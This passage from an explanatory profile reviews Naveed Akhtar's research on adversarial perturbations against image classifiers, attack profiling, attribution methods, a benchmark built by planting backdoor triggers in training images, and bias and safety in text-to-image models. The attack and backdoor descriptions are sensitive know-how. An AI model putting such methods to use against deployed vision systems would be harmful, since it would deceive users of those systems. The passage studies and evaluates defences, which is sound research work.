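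The first part is a correcting network, which takes an image and outputs a cleaned version. To train it, the team attached it to the classifier, kept the classifier's parameters fixed, and adjusted the correcting network until the combined system gave each image, clean or perturbed, the label that the classifier alone gave the clean version. The second part is a detector. It breaks the difference between the correcting network's input and output into frequencies and uses them to determine whether the image is perturbed. If it is, the classifier receives the corrected image. Otherwise it receives the original, because unnecessary correction can reduce accuracy by 1–2%.

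The team tested the system with three classifiers and 50,000 ImageNet images. For each classifier, they computed 50 universal perturbations, each changing the label of at least 80% of images. Half had a limit on their total size, and half had a limit on the largest change to any one pixel value. The team used 20 of the 25 in each group for training and five for testing. Computing more would have taken too long, so they combined the 20 into synthetic ones to make a training set of 250. For the test, they added perturbations at random to about half of 10,000 new images.

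The headline result was a success rate of up to 97.5%. This rate is the defended classifier's accuracy on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, as a percentage of its accuracy on clean images, not the share of attacks stopped. Because half the images were clean, a classifier with no defence would have scored about 60%.

The team also trained the defence for one classifier and used it to protect another. The table gives the results for perturbations with a limit on how much any pixel value can change.

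| Defence trained for | Attack on GoogLeNet | Attack on CaffeNet | Attack on VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 96.4% | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 95.2% | 88.9% |
| VGG-F | 88.4% | 93.5% | 92.2% |

VGG-F and CaffeNet have similar designs, and a defence trained for one protects the other well. The defence trained for GoogLeNet protects the other two only modestly, given that the score without any defence is about 60%.

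A more serious problem is that many defences with similarly good results failed once attackers knew about them and took them into account. The team's tests did not allow for this, and the main paper has no experiment in which the attacker targets the correcting network and the classifier together. In a footnote, Akhtar and colleagues concede that the combination may be open to stronger attacks if the correcting network isn't secret. They answer that the detector would spot stronger perturbations more easily, but they don't test this in the main paper. They also suggest keeping both parts secret, which gives little protection when the method's design is published. In their survey, written at about the same time, Akhtar and Mian wanted every new defence to be tested against attackers who take it into account.

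The defence could also fail against attacks that were not designed to defeat it. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) ran the Akhtar team's code on GoogLeNet. The correcting network coped with perturbations from the algorithm used in its training, but did very poorly against those from Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu's method. Several simple image transformations protected the classifier better. The three researchers had an attack to promote, but their explanation is convincing. All the original perturbations in Akhtar's experiments came from one algorithm, so even the "unseen" ones in the test were of the same kind as those used in training.

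By 2021, Akhtar seems to have had less confidence in this approach. The second survey notes that add-on detectors, a group that includes his own defence, were losing popularity at the leading venues, possibly because they are ad hoc compared with adversarial training.

### Using an attack to see what a network has learned

Perturbations usually look like noise, which became part of a debate about whether networks see as people do. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that much of networks' accuracy comes from patterns that predict the label but that people can't perceive, and that perturbations exploit these patterns. Other researchers took this as a sign that networks represent images very differently from people.

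Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, found it paradoxical that such a network could do so well on tasks that people define. They suspected that perturbations look like noise partly because attackers compute them for one image at a time, so that each reflects the peculiarities of that image. They looked instead for a single perturbation p that pushes many unrelated images towards the same label ℓ:

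maximise E[P(K(I + p) → ℓ)] subject to ‖p‖₂ ≤ η.

K is the classifier, E is the average over the images, and η limits the perturbation's size. The peculiarities of individual images should mostly cancel out in the average, leaving the features that the classifier associates with the label.

For each experiment, the team drew 256 random images from ImageNet. In the main examples, they left out pictures of the target class so that the class's features could not come from the images. They required an average probability of at least 80% for the target label. They repeatedly strengthened the regions of the perturbation that most activated the network's deeper layers, which made the patterns clearer.

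The perturbations form recognisable shapes. One computed for the label "nail" contains nail-like forms, and one for "centipede" contains segmented bodies with legs. Similar patterns appeared in four networks with different designs. When the team gave a perturbation made on one network to others, those networks also recognised the target class with high confidence.

This is good evidence that ordinary networks learn some features that people would recognise. But the evidence is mostly visual, and the team did not ask people who hadn't seen the labels to name the shapes. A network could also rely on both visible shapes and imperceptible patterns, so the pictures do not refute Ilyas. Jalwana and colleagues claimed only to have weakened the argument that networks and people see differently. They also used the method with classifiers trained to resist attacks to generate pictures, fill in missing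 regions and turn rough sketches into realistic images. The results look better than those of an earlier method with the same limit on the perturbation's size, though this comparison was also made by eye.

A longer journal version, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), added an attack in the usual sense. It fools a network about a whole class of objects and is designed to leave its labels for other classes unchanged. In the paper's example, one perturbation makes a network label ostriches as German shepherds but does not affect its label for a jellyfish. The attacker can compute the pattern in advance, as with a universal perturbation, but has much more control over the mistake. The team tested the attack on four ImageNet classifiers and on a face recognition network, where the equivalent mistake is to take one person for another.

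### Tracing an image back to the attack

The most recent of these projects fits the aim of the second DARPA grant. In *PRAT*, Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) tried to identify which attack had produced an altered image. Attack algorithms differ slightly in how they build a perturbation, and these differences leave traces. The team presented the work at an ICCV workshop.

The team made more than 180,000 adversarial images with 13 attacks and trained a model to identify which attack produced each image. The model identified the correct attack 80.14% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. It identified the correct family of related attacks 84.72% of the time.

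The model identified the family of only 57.2% of attacks that were not in its training data. Investigators would often face this harder problem, because attackers can modify an existing method or invent a new one, and those who know about profiling have a reason to disguise the traces. The technique is probably most useful against people who use published attack tools without changing them.

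## How has he tried to make vision models explainable and safer?

Akhtar's DECRA project was about "glass-box" machine perception. According to the Australian Research Council's summary, its premise was that people cannot yet clearly interpret how deep learning reaches its answers. Akhtar proposed to change this with algorithms grounded in theory and new building blocks for the networks. The summary also links the project to Australia's AI Ethics Framework for industry and governments, which has explainability and transparency among its key values.

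The public record of Akhtar's DECRA grant lists no results, so the acknowledgements in his papers better show what it produced. Two papers that credit the grant are about text-to-image models, which generate an image from a written description. One is about measuring bias without looking inside the models, and the other is about making their images safer. Neither lets a person follow a network's reasoning. Akhtar's three main papers on explanation came out in 2023, before the grant started, and at least two of them credit his intelligence fellowship instead.

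### How path attribution works

All three 2023 papers are about feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For an image, the parts are usually pixels. The simplest score is the gradient, which most adversarial attacks also use. The gradient can be misleading when the output has levelled off. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

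Path attribution compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any features. It moves gradually from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way. In integrated gradients, the best-known version, the path is a straight line and the score of feature i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output for the label and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

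In the example, the baseline is 0, so the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output, f(2) − f(0). With several features, the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

### What the 2023 papers changed

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Integrated gradients normally uses a black image as the baseline, so a black pixel has xᵢ = x′ᵢ and scores zero, however important it is. Another method, expected gradients, uses random training images instead, but often assigns too much importance to the background.

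*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) also describes a less obvious fault in integrated gradients. In its example, a model with two inputs outputs x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At the point (1.5, 1.5), the first input matters three times as much as the second. Yet integrated gradients scores the first input 2.5 and the second 3.5, because most of the path lies in the region where the other rule applies. At (4, 4), the same rule holds, but the scores are 10 and 6.

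The team solves this by taking baselines from images that the model treats similarly. They run the training images through the network, sort the outputs into a few clusters and find the cluster that the new image belongs to. They use representative images from that cluster as baselines, giving more weight to larger groups within it.

This is hard to reconcile with the original reason for using a path. In the one-variable example, any baseline between 1 and 2 lies on the same flat stretch as x = 2, so the score is zero again. Yang and colleagues answer that a large enough sample of similar images will contain pixels different enough to represent absence. This is plausible for photographs, but they don't prove it.

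They tested the method on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-34. The insertion test restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map makes the output recover quickly, and higher values are better. The deletion test removes those pixels first, so a good map makes the output fall quickly, and lower values are better.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
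|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradients | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.184 | 0.278 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

The new method beat the other path methods in every column, though sometimes by very little. Plain gradients did much better on the last test, where integrated gradients did worse than random scores. The method needs little computation once the clusters exist. On ResNet-34, it did better with five baselines than expected gradients did with 20. The team also introduced a measure called DiffID, the difference between insertion and deletion results. Removing pixels produces unnatural images, and they hoped the subtraction would cancel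 some of the distortion.

In *Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) objected to the common practice of dropping the minus signs from pixel scores. Researchers do this because path methods often give neighbouring pixels scores with opposite signs, even in a patch of nearly uniform colour, and unsigned scores produce a more sensible-looking map. But dropping the signs changes the ranking, so a pixel that scored −5 outranks one that scored 3. Completeness also holds only for the signed scores.

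Their correction filters the points on the path. For each pixel i and each point x̃, it checks whether

(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂F(x̃)/∂xᵢ > 0,

in other words, whether moving the pixel towards its value in the real image would raise the score for the label. The program averages the points that pass and discards the rest. A faster version applies a similar check to whole baselines.

The team added the correction to five existing methods, using the same number of gradient calculations for each, and all five scored better on DiffID. The gains mostly held in a stricter test on small photographs, in which the team removed pixels and retrained the networks. But every term that passes the filter is positive, so the corrected map cannot show that a pixel counts against the label. The filter also appears to remove the guarantee that the scores add up to the change from the chosen baseline.

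Path attribution borrows its theory from games in which players share a payout. In *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) argue that using it on deep vision models can conflict with the intuitions behind that theory and produce misleading scores. They identify conditions under which these scores do not arise, and change the method's baseline and the way it adds up gradients. They report consistent gains over earlier methods on several datasets and models.

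Other researchers still draw on this work. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) cites both papers that Yang led.

### Does a plausible map show how the model works?

A map can highlight the dog in a picture of a dog even if the network relied on the grass. *Greedy PIG* (2023), which proposes another path method, cites evidence that integrated gradients is sensitive to noise in the image and to retraining the model. Researchers have also proved that in some cases integrated gradients cannot identify spurious features, such as the grass. A map that looks right is therefore weak evidence of what the network relied on, and for an ordinary network nobody has the correct map to compare it with.

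Akhtar's group tried to get around this by building networks for which they knew the correct explanation. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) add a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and give those images a false label. The network learns to produce the false label whenever an image contains the trigger, so a correct explanation of that label should point to the trigger.

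The attribution method then scores the pixels of an image that contains the trigger, and the program replaces the highest-scoring ones with the corresponding pixels from the clean original. If the resulting attribution map is accurate, this removes the trigger and the network predicts the true label again. The team measures how much of the trigger the map found and how often the network still predicts the false label. They also check that confidence in the true label recovers, because a map can work like an adversarial attack and suppress the false label without restoring the true one.

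They applied the benchmark to nine attribution methods, including local path integration. They found early on that keeping or dropping the minus signs noticeably changed which regions the maps highlighted, so two teams can use the same method and publish different explanations.

The paper also weakens the evidence for the group's earlier work. Yang and colleagues criticise tests that remove pixels, because a network may react to the unnatural image rather than to the missing information. These tests include DiffID, which both of the 2023 papers led by Yang rely on. Their own benchmark largely avoids the problem because its replacement pixels come from a real photograph. They gave it 3.5 points out of 4 for reliability, compared with 2 to 3 for the alternatives, but they wrote the criteria themselves. A method that finds the trigger, an artificial cue that the researchers have made decisive,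 could still fail on ordinary decisions, which may depend on many features at once.

### Bias in more than 100 text-to-image models

Akhtar has worked on text-to-image models mostly with UWA researcher Jordan Vice and with Mian and Hartley, his partners on the national security grant. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) proposes three measures intended to capture bias without deciding in advance which kinds to look for. It tests them on four models and two deliberately biased variants of each.

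The "hallucination" score compares the set of objects in the prompt, X, with the set in the image, Y:

H = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

If someone asks for an apple and the model draws an apple on a tree, one of the two objects matches the request, so H is 0.5. Distribution bias, D, measures how evenly the unrequested objects are spread. A low value means the model keeps adding the same few objects. The miss rate, M, is the share of images in which a separate classifier fails to recognise the requested object.

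In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) applied these measures to 103 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The models dated from August 2022 to December 2024. The team had each model draw each of 100 objects three times, then used another program to caption the images and list what they contained. They combined the results into one score, −[ln D + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)], which is lower for less biased models.

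| Type of model | Hallucination | Miss rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation (general purpose) | 0.518 | 0.2% | −1.60 |
| Photo realism | 0.539 | 0.04% | −1.59 |
| Art | 0.616 | 5.4% | −1.16 |
| Animation and anime | 0.597 | 8.3% | −1.15 |

Art and animation models were more biased on average and became more so over time, while foundation models improved. Individual models varied a lot, though, and the least biased was an art model, Inkpunk. Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open models, did not improve steadily. Its score went from −1.64 for version 1.4 to −1.69 for version 2.1 and −1.77 for the large model of version 3.5, but the XL model released in between scored only −1.45. The average hallucination score of 0.55 means that the requested and detected objects overlapped by 45%, not the 55% that the paper states.

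"Bias" has an unusually broad meaning here. It includes an anime model turning every prompt into anime, which Vice and colleagues acknowledge is what its developer wanted, and harmless additions such as a tree behind an apple. They argue that social bias is one case of a more general tendency, so it makes sense to measure the general tendency first. But the combined score cannot show whether a model draws most doctors as men. It also depends on the captioning program, whose mistakes count as the model's. The study is most useful for comparing many models under the same conditions, and less useful for deciding whether any of them is fair.

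### Safer pictures without editing the model

Developers can make a text-to-image model safer by editing it to remove an unsafe concept. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) studied the side effects of this in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*. A model represents words as points in a space where related meanings lie close together. Editing typically moves an unsafe concept towards the region the model uses when it has no prompt, which also moves nearby concepts. After an edit against violence, one model left out both the knife and the meat when someone asked for a chef slicing meat.

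To measure the damage, the team took seven unsafe categories and had ChatGPT write ten harmless but related phrases for each, such as "gut-wrenching laughter". They then tested three editing methods, and the harmless phrases moved towards the no-prompt region by an average of 13.5% with UCE, 13.8% with Receler and 17.5% with SafeCLIP. With Receler and SafeCLIP, they moved slightly further than the unsafe concepts the developers wanted to remove.

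The alternative that Vice and colleagues propose leaves the model alone and changes how it generates a picture. These models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. When a detector flags a prompt as unsafe, the new method runs two such processes from the same noise. The original prompt guides one, and a safe description, such as "full clothing" for a sexual prompt, guides the other. At each early step t, the program combines the two partial images, Nₜ and Ñₜ, as

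w Nₜ + w̃ Ñₜ,

where w̃ is the weight of the safe version. The original prompt helps to preserve the layout of the scene, and the safe description changes the content. Blending stops once the result no longer closely resembles the initial noise, and a single process finishes the picture. A prompt that the detector considers harmless goes through the unchanged model, so the knife and the meat stay in.

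The team tested the method on a standard set of prompts that people had used to make inappropriate images. They counted an image as unsafe if either of two automatic classifiers flagged it.

| Method | Edits the model? | Unsafe images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unsafe images, Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | 48.9% | 36.9% |
| SafeCLIP | Yes | 32.6% | 17.2% |
| UCE | Yes | 31.3% | Not reported |
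| Receler | Yes | 27.0% | Not reported |
| Safe latent diffusion, strong setting | No | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| Blending, w̃ = 0.75 | No | 35.5% | 29.4% |
| Blending, w̃ = 0.95 | No | 12.8% | 11.9% |

At the highest weight, blending had the lowest overall rate of unsafe images on both models. It beat safe latent diffusion, an older method that also leaves the model unedited, by less than one percentage point, and the older method was much better at preventing sexual images. At w̃ = 0.75, blending increased the share of unsafe images from sexual prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 26.5% to 35.9%. Good protection therefore requires the safe description to supply 95% of the blend.

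The detector is a bigger uncertainty. It recognised unsafe prompts almost perfectly, but on the main collection it chose the right category, which determines the safe description, only 42–56% of the time, depending on the version. For the safety tests, Vice and colleagues used the collection's own labels instead, so the method had better information than it would in a working system. They also say it does zero damage to harmless concepts because it doesn't edit the model, but this is true only if the detector lets harmless prompts through. They don't report in the main paper how often it flags phrases like "gut-wrenching laughter". The method also takes longer to generate an image, can add or lose objects, and may slightly reduce image quality.

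This paper probably won Akhtar his 2025 workshop prize. The University of Melbourne doesn't name the winning paper, but this is the only one of his among the five in the Computer Vision Foundation's proceedings, *Safe and Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems* (2025).

### What he has written about trustworthy AI

Akhtar also co-wrote "A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models", which appeared in an Association for Computing Machinery journal in October 2025, according to the bibliography *Naveed Akhtar*. It extends his survey writing beyond computer vision.

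His views on the risks of AI appear mainly in co-authored papers, so they are not his alone. In the re-calibration paper, Yang and colleagues link explanation to users' safety and privacy. They also warn that their method needs full access to the model and its inputs, which makes it important to protect trained models and training data. This creates a difficulty for outside auditors, because the access that helps them explain a model would also help someone attack it.

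Vice and colleagues worry that hobbyists can now adapt and share image generators without saying enough about their biases. They want public tools that can test a model from its outputs alone. In the safety paper, they add that filters can remove culturally relevant content and so discriminate against the people it matters to. They therefore prefer adjustable controls, with the model's provider defining the unsafe categories. The provider could then adapt a model to different cultures, but would also decide where safety becomes censorship. In these papers, Akhtar and his co-authors recommend better measurements and safeguards rather than particular laws.
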